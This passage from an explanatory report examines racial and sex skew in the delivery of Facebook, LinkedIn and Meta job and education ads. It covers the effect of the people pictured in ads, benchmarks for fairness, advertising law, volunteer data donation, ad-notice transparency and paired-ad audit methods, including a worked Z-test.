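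| Technician | 28%, then 67% | 64%, then 44% | 21%, then 43% |

In 2021 the people pictured in the ads depended on the job. A year later most ads used one picture of a mixed group, so the percentages barely varied between jobs. A reverse image search showed that the 2021 pictures were generic and did not appear on the employers' own pages. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova infer from this a possible deliberate attempt to discriminate. That inference seems too strong, because a careless choice of stock photographs would also produce generic pictures, and the pictures they call stereotypical include a White woman for a senior software engineer. The switch to group pictures does show that an advertiser can easily replace one-sex pictures. It is unknown whether pictures of mixed groups also lead to more even ad delivery, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only single faces.

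### How much the mix of pictures matters

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova combine their own findings with the lumber result to argue that the algorithm amplifies small imbalances. They imagine an employer running 100 ads for lumber jobs, 51 showing a White man and 49 a Black man, to an audience split equally by race. By the figures above, pictures of White men reach an audience that is 72% White and pictures of Black men one that is 45% White. If each ad appears equally often, the White share of the whole audience is

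0.51 × 72% + 0.49 × 45% = 58.8%

The audience is thus 58.8% White and 41.2% Black, a gap of 17.5 points from a two-point difference in the pictures.

But the two researchers acknowledge in a footnote that an equal split of pictures still gives an audience that is 58.5% White, a gap of 17 points. The extra picture of a White man adds only about half a point to that gap, and the other 97% comes from the algorithm's unequal response to the two pictures. A White face raises the White share of the lumber audience to 22 points above half, while a Black face lowers it to only 5 points below.

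If *s* is the share of ads that show a White man, the White share of the audience is 0.45 + 0.27*s*. Raising *s* by one percentage point therefore raises the White share by only about a quarter of a point. To reach equal numbers of Black and White people, the employer would have to show a Black man in about 81 of the 100 ads.

The lumber job's lean towards White users seems to come from the job rather than the state of the ad market. Kaplan and colleagues ran all 11 job ads at the same time to the same audience, and even the ads with White faces reached audiences that were on average 56% Black. Something in the lumber advertising, such as the text, the background or the linked page, led Facebook to favour White users. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues had already found in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that Facebook delivered job ads along stereotypical lines when every ad had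 the same targeting and bidding strategy.

### Which mix of people would be fair

The trucking advertisers with the most pictures included women in at least 17% of them. That figure is about twice women's share of American truck drivers and about a third of an equal share, which would be 50%. Whether these advertisers showed too few women therefore depends on whether they are compared with the current workforce or with equal representation.

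Comparing the pictures with the current workforce is easiest, because the government publishes the figures by occupation. It also doesn't hold employers to a mix of workers that the labour market cannot supply. But it makes the results of past exclusion the standard, so a haulage firm could show one woman for every eleven men indefinitely. The comparison is also hard to apply to small campaigns. In a campaign with 20 pictures, each picture is 5% of the total, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova ask whether a single woman would then be enough.

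A local benchmark suits a plumber who hires in one town better than national averages do, but it requires working out how many qualified people of each group live there. Using equal numbers as the benchmark requires no data, but it ignores any real difference between groups in who is qualified or interested.

Organisations that have had to pick a benchmark do not always choose the workforce. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a US state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses. Women own 39% of American businesses, but the agency aimed for an audience that was half women, like the state's population, because it did not want its ads to widen the gap. Its target was for the people who saw the ads, not the people pictured in them, but employers face the same choice of benchmark when they select pictures.

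Nagaraj Rao and Korolova also draw on jury selection rules. American courts require the jury pool to be a fair cross-section of the community. Under the test from *Duren v. Missouri*, a 1979 Supreme Court case, a court compares the make-up of the pool with that of the people in the area who are eligible to serve, and case law limits how far the two may differ. Applied to job ads, the test would compare the people pictured in a firm's ads with the people who could do the job and live close enough to commute. Courts can get the jury figures from the census fairly easily, but there may be no count of, for example, the lorry drivers who live within an hour of a depot in Toledo.

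Another problem with any fixed benchmark is that some employers depart from it on purpose. DHS Logistics Solution showed women in all three of its pictures of truck drivers. Black Career Network, which recruits Black professionals, has an obvious reason to show mostly Black people. Employers cannot target job ads by race or sex, so pictures are one of the few ways left to reach groups underrepresented among their workers, and the experiments suggest that this works for race. But White men in the United States have sued employers over measures meant to make up for past discrimination, and it is unsettled how long such measures may continue.

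Judging job ads by their audience instead of their pictures would avoid some of these difficulties, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova lean toward this approach. The lumber example supports them, because an employer who showed Black men in 81 of 100 ads would look biased to anyone counting pictures, even though its audience would be balanced. The audience test would still need a benchmark, and it would miss people who saw the ad but took the pictures as a sign that they weren't wanted.

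### Pictures in the law

Title VII bans job ads that indicate a preference by sex or race, and a picture can arguably do that as well as words can. The law on this is most developed for housing, where courts applying the Fair Housing Act ask whether an ordinary reader would take an ad to express a preference, whatever the advertiser intended. Legal scholars cited by Nagaraj Rao and Korolova compare ads that feature only White models with the old newspaper columns headed "Male Help Wanted", since both can discourage people from pursuing an opportunity.

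The two researchers argue that the same reasoning extends to job ads. Their main example is the clothing retailer Abercrombie & Fitch, which settled a discrimination case in 2004. The company had favoured a mostly White, "all-American" college look, and it agreed to make its marketing reflect the country's population so that minorities would not feel discouraged from applying. The settlement is an example of using the population as a benchmark, but it binds only the parties and does not establish what the law requires of other employers.

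The ordinary-reader standard also suits newspapers better than Facebook. Someone who read the same paper every week could notice that the models were always White. A Facebook user may see one ad with one man in it, which would hardly suggest a preference. The pattern appears only when someone collects all the ads in the campaign. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that even if a picture alone may not clearly show bias, it could reveal an unlawful preference when the platform also withholds the ad from people unlike the person pictured. They leave open how a court would treat this argument.

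Platforms have so far concentrated on the wording of ads. Meta and LinkedIn both give advertisers guidance on inclusive language, and Nagaraj Rao and Korolova want the companies to extend it to pictures. Meta's rules for employment ads, as updated in May 2026, set detailed limits on an ad's audience but do not cover the people shown in its pictures.

### When software makes or picks the picture

Meta is taking over more of the work of making ads. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that advertisers will need to provide only context and guidance. Meta also plans to build its new image generator, Muse Image, into Advantage+, its suite of automated ad tools (MediaPost, *Meta Adding 'Reasoning' Image-Generator To Ad Suite*, 2026). If a haulage firm asked such a tool for a picture of a driver and got a man, nobody at the firm would have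 decided to show a man.

It is unclear whether employers can use these tools for job ads. Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune that Meta had barred them from its first generative tools, along with housing, credit and political advertisers. In September 2024, Rocha (2024), in *Implementing Generative AI API Features for Ads Creative*, wrote on Meta's behalf only that job ads "may not have immediate access" to all the features. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated in June 2026, does not address job ads. Its background generator works only on product images, so it would not add a driver to the cab.

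Employers can still use other companies' image generators, which have biases of their own. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) asked DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 for pictures of people in science and engineering jobs. They used 150 prompts in three forms: English, the German masculine job title that traditionally covers both sexes, and the German form that names both women and men. Men were over-represented with all three forms. Naming both sexes reduced the bias but did not remove it, so the wording of a job title can affect who appears in the picture.

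*The Face of Persuasion* (2025), which covers advertising more broadly, found racial bias in ads from three image generators, with Black people greatly under-represented in clothing and shopping ads. Language models also showed preferences by race and sex when asked to pick the most persuasive of several ads that differed only in the person shown. No published study appears to have counted the people in AI-made job ads.

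Software can also decide which of the employer's pictures people see. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a tool that makes several versions of an ad and shows each user the version they are most likely to respond to. If the tool chose the faces in an ad for a driving job this way, men might see a male driver and women a female one. That might encourage more women to apply. But there would be no single ad for an ordinary reader to judge, and a woman could think the firm employs many women when it employs none.

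*Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment that did not involve job ads, measured how Meta divides a budget between pictures. One photograph ran in four versions, with light or dark skin and cropped or uncropped. The light-skinned versions received half of the money when the researchers fixed the budget and 83% when Meta optimised it. Yet people liked both about equally often (26.4% of those who saw a light-skinned version and 26.2% of those who saw a dark-skinned one). The test cost only about $42 per setting for this photograph, so the exact percentage means little, but the tilt towards lighter skin matters for employers. A firm could upload equal numbers of pictures of Black and White drivers and find that Meta had spent most of its money on the White ones, while the US ad library would show only a balanced set of pictures.

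The ordinary-reader standard does not depend on intent, so an employer could be liable for a picture that software chose. Meta's terms also make advertisers responsible for previewing AI-generated material before they publish it. Meta may attach an "AI info" label to the ad, but the label does not show whether the employer asked for a picture of a man or the software supplied one.

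## Collecting the ads that users see

In the United States, Meta's ad library shows the pictures in a job ad but not the audience the employer selected. Meta gives people who receive the ad some of this targeting information in a notice headed "Why am I seeing this ad?". Reporters and researchers have collected ads, often along with these notices, by asking volunteers to install software that copies them from their screens. Starting in 2017, these copies revealed that dozens of employers had excluded women or older people from the audiences for their job ads.

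### Job ads closed by age and sex

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, asked readers to install a browser extension that collected political ads on Facebook, and it also picked up job ads. In December 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large employers had used age to limit who saw their job ads. Verizon aimed an ad for financial analysts at people aged 25 to 36, and UPS aimed one for package handlers at people aged 18 to 24.

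The software company HubSpot aimed a Facebook ad for a social media director at people aged 27 to 40, so people outside those ages could not have supplied a copy from their browsers. Mark Edelstein, a 58-year-old social media marketer in St. Louis, saw Facebook ads for HubSpot's products but not the job ad. He said he would have applied.

In September 2018, ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men* identified 15 employers that had advertised jobs to only one sex in the previous year. The notice on an ad from NTB Trucking, a Michigan company, described its audience as "men ages 21 and older who live near Jackson, Michigan". Of 91 ads from Uber's recruiting arm, 87 went only to men, one went only to women and three were not restricted by sex. The same day, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Communications Workers of America and a law firm filed charges with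 the EEOC against Facebook and ten employers. The ACLU had found men-only ads by opening these notices, according to Fortune (2018).

In *This Time, ProPublica, We Disagree*, Rob Goldman acknowledged on Facebook's behalf that the notices were why ProPublica could identify the age-limited ads. But some of the best-known findings of these years came from test purchases, in which reporters bought an ad to see whether the platform would accept it.

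| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Facebook accepted housing ads that excluded people by race (2016 and 2017) | Test purchases by ProPublica |
| Employers limited Facebook job ads by age (2017) | Ads and notices from readers' browsers |
| Google and LinkedIn accepted job ads that excluded people over 40 (2017) | Test purchases by ProPublica |
| T-Mobile, Amazon and others limited job ads by age (union lawsuit, 2017) | Ads that the union's lawyers said they had discovered on Facebook |
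| Employers limited Facebook job ads to one sex (2018) | Readers' ads and notices; notices the ACLU opened |

A test purchase proves that a platform will sell a discriminatory ad, while an ad collected from a user, together with its notice, is evidence that a particular employer bought one.

Several employers called their settings a mistake. The city of Omaha had shown an ad for a civil rights investigator only to women, and its human resources director said that the one person who ran its social media had not realised this. Others said the ad was part of a wider campaign. The Pennsylvania State Police, whose ad went to men aged 20 to 40, said that they ran other ads for women. A notice describes a single ad, so nobody outside Facebook and the police could check that claim.

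Facebook defended age targeting on similar grounds. Goldman compared it to advertising in a magazine with young readers, and argued that an employer's marketing should be judged by whether it was inclusive as a whole. ProPublica pointed out that anyone who buys a copy of Teen Vogue can see its ads, which is not true of age-limited ads on Facebook.

### What regulators and the settlements changed

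The EEOC's findings against seven employers in July 2019 conflict with Facebook's defence because they treated limiting an ad's audience as the violation. According to the ACLU's *In Historic Decision on Digital Bias, EEOC Finds Employers Violated Federal Law*, the union and workers had filed charges against 66 employers, 56 over age alone and ten over both age and sex. The EEOC found against Capital One, Edward Jones, Enterprise Holdings and DriveTime for excluding older workers, and against Nebraska Furniture Mart, Renewal by Andersen and Sandhills Publishing for excluding women as well. The findings were not court judgments, and the employers could then settle or go to court, as ProPublica's *Employers Used Facebook to Keep Women and Older Workers From Seeing Job Ads* explained.

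In March 2019, Facebook settled five cases that civil rights groups, a union, job seekers and consumers had brought since 2016, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019). Facebook agreed to remove sex and age from the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads, which was the origin of today's special ad category. It also agreed to let the plaintiffs test the platform and to work with researchers on unintended bias in its algorithms. For housing ads, it promised a page where any user could search all current ads, including those that had never appeared in their feed, but the settlements did not provide such a page for job ads.

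The changes also made the notices much less useful for finding discrimination in job ads, because every correctly labelled job ad now has the same age and sex settings. A notice can still reveal that an employer left off the label and selected men, but not that an algorithm showed an ad open to everyone mostly to men. By the end of 2019, ProPublica's *Facebook Ads Can Still Discriminate Against Women and Older Workers* had reported, based on new test ads, that audiences could still skew towards men or younger workers.

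### How complete the notices are

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the notices of that period in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They persuaded 35 colleagues and relatives to install an extension that copied ads and notices, then bought ads aimed at those people. This let them compare each notice with the targeting settings they had chosen. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

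A typical notice opened with one reason, such as an interest in electronic music, and never gave more, even when the researchers had required people to match two or three attributes. When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook seemed to show the most common one, so an advertiser could hide a revealing attribute by adding a trivial one, such as using Facebook on a phone. In three campaigns that excluded people with a certain attribute, the exclusion never appeared in the notice.

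The age range, sex and location appeared separately, after the words "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad". The location was unreliable. In 65 campaigns the researchers did not choose a location, yet every notice listed one as their choice, apparently the volunteer's own.

This design would explain the pattern in the table above. The notice always had a place for age and sex, so volunteers' copies could expose employers who restricted their ads by either. The notice would probably not have shown that an advertiser had excluded an ethnic group, and reporters had to buy ads to prove that Facebook allowed this.

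Meta has since redesigned the notice. Pavón (2023) announced in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that the notice would also summarise, by topic, the user's activity on and off Meta's services that may inform the models that deliver ads. Meta extended this version to Instagram in stages, ending with the video feed Reels in April 2025.

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people and examined Facebook's explanations of why users saw the ads for local businesses and services. These explanations should mention the user's area or something the user did, but 67% gave only generic facts, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. The researchers suspect that Meta's software chose the audience for these ads, an option now available to advertisers, but they could not confirm this because Meta does not disclose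 which ads use it.

In the newest test, Benzaamia and colleagues analysed 48,511 ad explanations that volunteers in Germany had received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Instagram gave specific values, such as an exact age range, in 99.6% of its explanations, while 98.9% of YouTube's were vague. YouTube's explanations also left out real reasons. When the researchers triggered identical ads by typing the same searches into four profiles, only the profile with both personalisation and search history switched on received an explanation that mentioned search terms.

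Meta's notices now list the advertiser's choices separately from the user's own activity. They also include some information that Meta's EU ad library omits, such as interests and the use of a custom audience. If the haulage firm uploaded a list of its current drivers, a driver who opened the notice would learn that he was on a list, but not that nearly everyone else on it was a man.

The notices are least informative about the platform's own use of sex and age. In the German data, Meta's notices attributed every demographic reason to the advertiser. Yet according to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that it used sex and age to determine who sees an ad. A woman shown a nursing ad partly because of her sex could therefore receive a notice that mentioned only her interest in healthcare.

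### From a volunteer's screen to a dataset

A data-donation project starts by recruiting participants. ProPublica appealed to its readers, Andreou and colleagues asked people they knew, and Castleman and Korolova paid people $12 to $20 an hour through Prolific, a site for finding research subjects.

The software then has to recognise the ads. Andreou and colleagues' extension looked for signs such as the "Sponsored" tag, copied the ad and requested its notice. Facebook stopped supplying notices after about ten requests an hour, so the extension queued its requests. Such software needs constant repair, and Benzaamia and colleagues have gaps in their Facebook data because changes to the site interrupted collection. Extensions cannot read phone apps, so volunteers may have to take screenshots or record the screen.

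Software that copies only ads can still expose personal information, because an ad can reveal that its reader is engaged to be married or which university they attended. Projects limit this risk by leaving out friends' posts, removing names and account details, and storing as little data as possible. Castleman and Korolova also made some of the sharing optional.

To analyze the notices, Benzaamia and colleagues sampled 500 ads a month from each platform, among volunteers who had seen at least 20, and used text patterns to classify the reason in each notice as, for instance, demographic or location. Researchers studying job ads must first separate them from other ads. ProPublica's reporters picked them out of a collection meant for political ads, then noted the age and sex in each notice and asked the employers to comment.

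Later projects improved on these methods but focused on other subjects. New York University's Ad Observatory collected mainly political ads. The Markup, another non-profit newsroom, paid a national panel to run software called Citizen Browser, which captured their Facebook feeds. It reported in 2021 that advertisers had limited credit card ads by age, although Facebook's rules for credit and job ads forbade this. The Australian Ad Observatory gathered Facebook ads from volunteers across the country. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024) used its data to show that Facebook's notices about why users see an ad do not always match how Meta's system works. None of these three projects appears to have published findings on job ads.

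In a 2023 study they called a sociotechnical audit, Lam and others recorded the ads that 244 people saw over one week, then replaced each person's ads with a partner's for a second week. The study did not focus on job ads, but its method could suit them. Swapping job ads between women and men would show how women respond to vacancies that a platform had picked for men, which ordinary click data cannot show.

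### Unrepresentative volunteers and missing ads

People who install ad-collecting software differ from other users. About three quarters of Castleman and Korolova's participants were women, partly because of the topics the study covered. This difference makes it hard to estimate how common discriminatory targeting is, and ProPublica described its collection as a tiny sample. It matters little for finding individual cases, since one notice with "men ages 21 and older" is enough to raise the question with the employer.

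Delivery skew is much harder to find in donated data. Suppose an ad for a driving job reaches 20,000 of 200 million users, or one in 10,000. A panel of 2,000 volunteers would include, on average, 0.2 people who saw it, so most such ads would never appear in the data. Pooling 500 similar ads would produce about 100 sightings. Even if the panel were a random sample, that would be enough to estimate men's share of the audience only to within about ten percentage points.

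Data collected from users also does not show why someone did not see an ad. A woman may not have seen a job ad because the employer's list excluded her, because Meta's relevance estimator gave her a low score, or because she was offline that day. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) lists harms that the people affected cannot see among the main limits of audits that rely on users.

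Donated ads are better for checking a platform's own disclosures. Benzaamia and colleagues searched Meta's EU library for ads their volunteers had received within the past year. The library lacked 170 of 351 Facebook ads (48%) and 39 of 438 Instagram ads (9%), though some may have been there under details the researchers could not match. For the ads they found, the ages and sexes in the library always agreed with those in the notices. But Meta supplies both, so the agreement does not prove that either is complete.

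### Blocked tools and legal risk

Platforms can obstruct this work. In January 2019 Facebook changed its site so that ProPublica's extension could no longer read the notices. In August 2021 it suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others at the Ad Observatory, which cut off their access to its tools for studying political ads. Facebook cited users' privacy and its obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

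American researchers have also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors could have argued that breaking a website's terms of service counted. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics challenged the law because they wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination using fictitious job seekers and employers. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington held that breaching a site's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the act. It therefore dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. Its interpretation of the act does not bind other courts.

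The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but left open whether contract terms can ever define what access is authorised. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy gives fictional accounts on hiring sites as an example of conduct that does not by itself warrant federal charges. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, and platforms can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. The ruling is little help to a donation project, because personalised ads and their notices appear inside a volunteer's account. The United States still seems to have no statute that specifically protects this kind of research.

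Volunteers in the EU can also use data protection law to request a copy of their data and pass it to researchers. These copies are of limited use for studying job ads. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) found that the files from Instagram and YouTube identify the ads a person viewed, while TikTok's do not separate ads from other videos. None of the three platforms included information about how the ads were targeted.

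## Testing delivery by running matched job ads

Ads copied from volunteers' screens can show that an employer excluded women from a driving job, but not why a woman who was eligible for the job never saw the ad. An auditor can get closer to an answer by buying job ads, choosing the audience and reading the platform's report on who saw them. This does not require the platform's cooperation. Because the auditor controls the targeting, a skewed audience must have some other cause, such as the platform's predictions or the price of reaching different people.

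### One ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries with the text "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and opened it to all adults. Men received 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women.

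Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, on 0.167% of impressions against 0.131%, so it is unlikely that Facebook stopped showing it to women because they ignored it. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. World Bank data showed no consistent tendency for the gap to be wider in countries where fewer women work or go to school, as it should have been if the algorithm had learned local prejudice.

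Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the difference to price. In 2016 Facebook's suggested bids averaged about five cents more for women than for men, when the overall average was 45 cents. Women aged 25 to 44 were the most expensive group to reach. In the Scientific American article *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker said that "female eyeballs are more expensive" because women make more of a household's purchasing decisions. The careers site set the same maximum bid for everyone, at first 20 cents a click, so shops would have outbid it more often for ads shown to women.

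Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. They paid almost the same for clicks from women and men, about 12.1 cents each. This is consistent with the campaign winning only the cheaper auctions, but it does not show that the campaign lost the expensive ones. Their click rates also cover only the women Facebook chose to show the ad, so Facebook may have predicted fewer clicks from other women.

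Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Discrimination through optimization*, giving the same ad daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. An employer with a small budget can therefore reach proportionally fewer women without intending to.

Price cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some ads in the same study reached audiences that were more than 90% women. An advertiser who looks at one campaign cannot separate the two effects. Corpus and Koenecke had 31 weeks of figures from the state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses. The campaign that aimed for clicks consistently skewed towards men, who also clicked more often, but the researchers could not tell whether predictions, prices or something else caused the skew.

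Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing Facebook's code would not have warned anyone of the price effect, since a reader would have found a program that tries to buy clicks cheaply. They tried to correct the imbalance by running separate ads for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because its anti-discrimination policy forbids job ads aimed at one sex.

### Running two ads at once

A paired-ad audit controls for price by running two ads at the same time. If women cost more to reach that day, they cost more for both ads. The auditor then compares the two audiences, and a difference between them suggests that the platform treated the ads differently. Imana and colleagues used this method to test Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021.

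1. They took North Carolina's public voter file, which gives each voter's name, postcode, county, sex, race and age, and drew up lists with roughly equal numbers of men and women.
2. They uploaded each list as a custom audience. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts, so a list of 900,000 voters became an audience of about 104,000 people. Facebook does not disclose its match rate.
3. They wrote two ads with neutral text and pictures, such as a company logo, and linked each one to a real vacancy. Both ads had the same audience, objective and budget, which was $50 each.
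4. They started both ads at the same time and let them run for a day or until the money ran out.
5. They read off the sex of the people who saw each ad. Facebook reports this. LinkedIn reports location but not sex, so the researchers had drawn the men on each list from one half of the state's counties and the women from the other half.
6. They tested whether the difference between the two ads was larger than chance would produce, then repeated the experiment on other lists, so that Facebook and LinkedIn could not reuse what they had learned about who responded.

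The test in the last step is a Z-test for a difference between two proportions:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each ad, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two audiences, and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. The denominator estimates how far apart the two shares would typically be by chance. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one test in twenty.

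In an invented example, a grocery service and a pizza chain each show an ad for drivers to 2,000 people. The grocery ad reaches 1,000 women (50%) and the pizza ad reaches 900 (45%), so women make up 47.5% of the two audiences combined.

Z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)) = 0.05 / 0.0158 = 3.2

If the platform treated the two ads alike, a gap this large would turn up about once in 650 tests. If each ad had reached only 400 people, the same five-point gap would give a Z of 1.4, and the auditor could not rule out chance. The audit compares the two audiences with each other rather than with an even split, so it would find no skew if both were 40% women.

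The formula assumes that each observation is a different person. Imana and colleagues counted impressions, so someone who saw an ad four times counted four times, which makes Z too large. If everyone saw the ads four times, Z would be twice what it should be. Halving Z could overturn a borderline result, but not the Z-scores of 11 or more that they found for some Facebook ads.

### Using location to measure race

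Kaplan and colleagues used location as a proxy for race because Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad. Ali and colleagues had developed the technique within North Carolina. It relies on Facebook's reports of where people saw an ad by television market, an area whose residents receive the same local stations. One of their target lists contained 400,000 White voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington markets and 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte and other markets. A second list reversed the races.

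Running the ad to both lists keeps differences between places from being mistaken for racial skew. Suppose people in Raleigh are online more, and with each list the ad gets 300 impressions there and 200 in Charlotte. The audience would appear 60% White with the first list and 40% White with the second. Together, the lists give 500 impressions for each race, so the apparent skew came from location. If the ad had instead got 300 of its 500 impressions in Raleigh with the first list and 300 of 500 in Charlotte with the second, the audience would have been 60% White both times, and location could not explain the skew.

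About 10% of the impressions fell outside the chosen markets, because people travel, move house or have out-of-date records. Auditors discard these.

### Separating the platform from the market

For *Discrimination through optimization*, researchers spent more than $8,500 on ads. They began with subjects where nobody would object to some skew in who saw the ads. An ad for bodybuilding reached more than 75% men, while one for cosmetics, with the same target audience and budget, reached more than 90% women. The picture affected who saw an ad far more than the text did. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the sex ratios of their audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

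This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the picture itself instead of waiting for users to react. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. When ads were open to all American adults, those with pictures of stereotypically male interests reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with 44% for stereotypically female ones. The transparent versions produced similar results, which users could not have caused by reacting to pictures they couldn't see.

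The researchers then ran ads for 11 kinds of job at the same time, each with five different pictures and all targeted at the same audience. The people who saw the lumber ads were 90% men and 72% White. Those who saw the supermarket cashier ads were 85% women, and those who saw the taxi ads were 75% Black. The 11 jobs form 55 pairs, so a few would differ by chance, but most of the differences remained significant after the researchers tightened the threshold to allow for this.

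The racial results for job ads are less certain than the results for sex. The researchers ran the job ads with only one pairing of races and locations, and tested the reverse pairing only for housing ads. If lumber work appeals more to people around Raleigh than around Charlotte, some of the racial skew may come from geography. Geography seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between lumber and taxi driving, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap it does explain. The researchers also caution that other employers' lumber ads might reach different audiences.

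Facebook had already disputed the charge that its delivery systems created discrimination, saying the US housing department had "no evidence" of this when the department sued it in March 2019. In an earlier case, it had argued that Section 230 protected it, partly because advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this claim about advertisers misleading, and their results support them because the advertiser in their experiments made the same choices for every job. After they posted the study, Facebook asked them to relabel the racial results as estimates, and they did.

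### Pairing employers instead of occupations

A platform could still defend the difference between lumber and cashier ads by arguing that more men in the audience had forestry experience and the algorithm found them. Title VII lets employers select on qualifications, so Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to remove that defence. They paired two employers offering nearly the same job, one with a mostly male workforce and one with many more women. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's is about as qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart. If Facebook shows the Instacart ad to more women, qualifications cannot be the reason.

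They ran three such pairs, each on three different lists. The table shows how many of the three runs had a statistically significant difference between the two ads. Conversion and reach are the objectives the researchers chose for the ads.

| Job | Employers, with women's share of the workforce | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's 2%, Instacart over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
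| Software engineer | Nvidia 19% of all staff and perhaps 14% of technical staff, Netflix 35% of technical staff | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive 18%, Reeds Jewelers 62% (averages for car dealers and jewellers) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the ad from the employer with more women reached a higher share of women. The researchers had labelled these as job ads, which put them in the special ad category, but this did not prevent the skew. The gaps were smaller with the reach objective but mostly remained. That weakens another defence, that the platform only did what the advertiser asked, because an advertiser who chooses the reach objective is not asking for people who are likely to click.

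Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the 2019 study but was not involved in this one, discussed the control in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). He said someone might argue that selling cars and selling jewellery take different skills, but he thought the differences between the delivery jobs were negligible. In his view, Facebook could no longer call the skew "defensible by law".

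That goes beyond what the experiment shows. The control rules out differences in qualifications but not in interest, and women may like Instacart's jobs more. The experiment can't settle whether a platform may legally act on an average difference in interest between the sexes, or whether Title VII covers platforms at all. The researchers were careful on the Title VII point when they explained the control to The Intercept (2021). Their paper ties the defence to bona fide occupational qualifications, but no delivery job requires the driver to be of one sex. The control instead blocks the broader defence that the ad went to the people best able to do the work.

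The choice of pairs also depends on incomplete workforce data. The figure for Domino's comes from a pay report on some of its stores in Britain, although the advertised job was in North Carolina. If the figure is wrong, the researchers may have picked a poor pair, but they did not use the figure to calculate skew.

### How much the LinkedIn result shows

The one significant LinkedIn run barely passed the threshold, with a Z of about 2.15. Nine independent tests of a perfectly even-handed platform would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the skew. It describes the result as the opposite of what the researchers expected, but reports that more women saw the jeweller's ad, which is what they expected.

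The samples were too small to establish that LinkedIn's delivery is neutral. LinkedIn hides viewers' locations in counties where two or fewer people saw an ad, so the researchers could not assign a sex to between 31% and 44% of impressions in the runs they broke down. In one run, that left 474 usable impressions for Domino's, 49.2% of them to women, and 426 for Instacart, 54.5% of them to women. The 5.3-point gap is in the expected direction, with a Z of 1.6, but the counts are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 12 points in that direction to about one point in the other. For the software engineer ads in the same series, the gap was half a point.

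LinkedIn looks better than Facebook, where all nine runs with the conversion objective showed a significant skew. But the audit could have missed a skew of a few points on LinkedIn, which would matter because many employers use the platform for hiring.

### Colleges

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), by the same three researchers, applied the method to race by pairing ads for for-profit and public colleges. In the US, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. All the colleges in the study offered online degrees, and most admitted nearly everyone who applied. The researchers advertised them on Meta with neutral pictures and showed each pair of ads to an audience and to its reversed version. The for-profit college's ad reached a higher share of Black users in all six experiments, and the difference was statistically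 significant in five. The gaps widened when the researchers used pictures of students from the colleges' own ads.

For the third set of ads, the researchers chose for-profit colleges that had faced legal action or fines over deceptive marketing. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, had an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the Colorado State University ad. Being shown more ads for such colleges may put a group at a disadvantage.

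These results show that between April 2023 and April 2024 the delivery algorithm still behaved as it had before on ads where Meta had no obligation to correct it. They do not show how well Meta's Variance Reduction System works on job ads, because the system did not cover education ads and Meta did not require advertisers to label them.

### When auditors have to guess race

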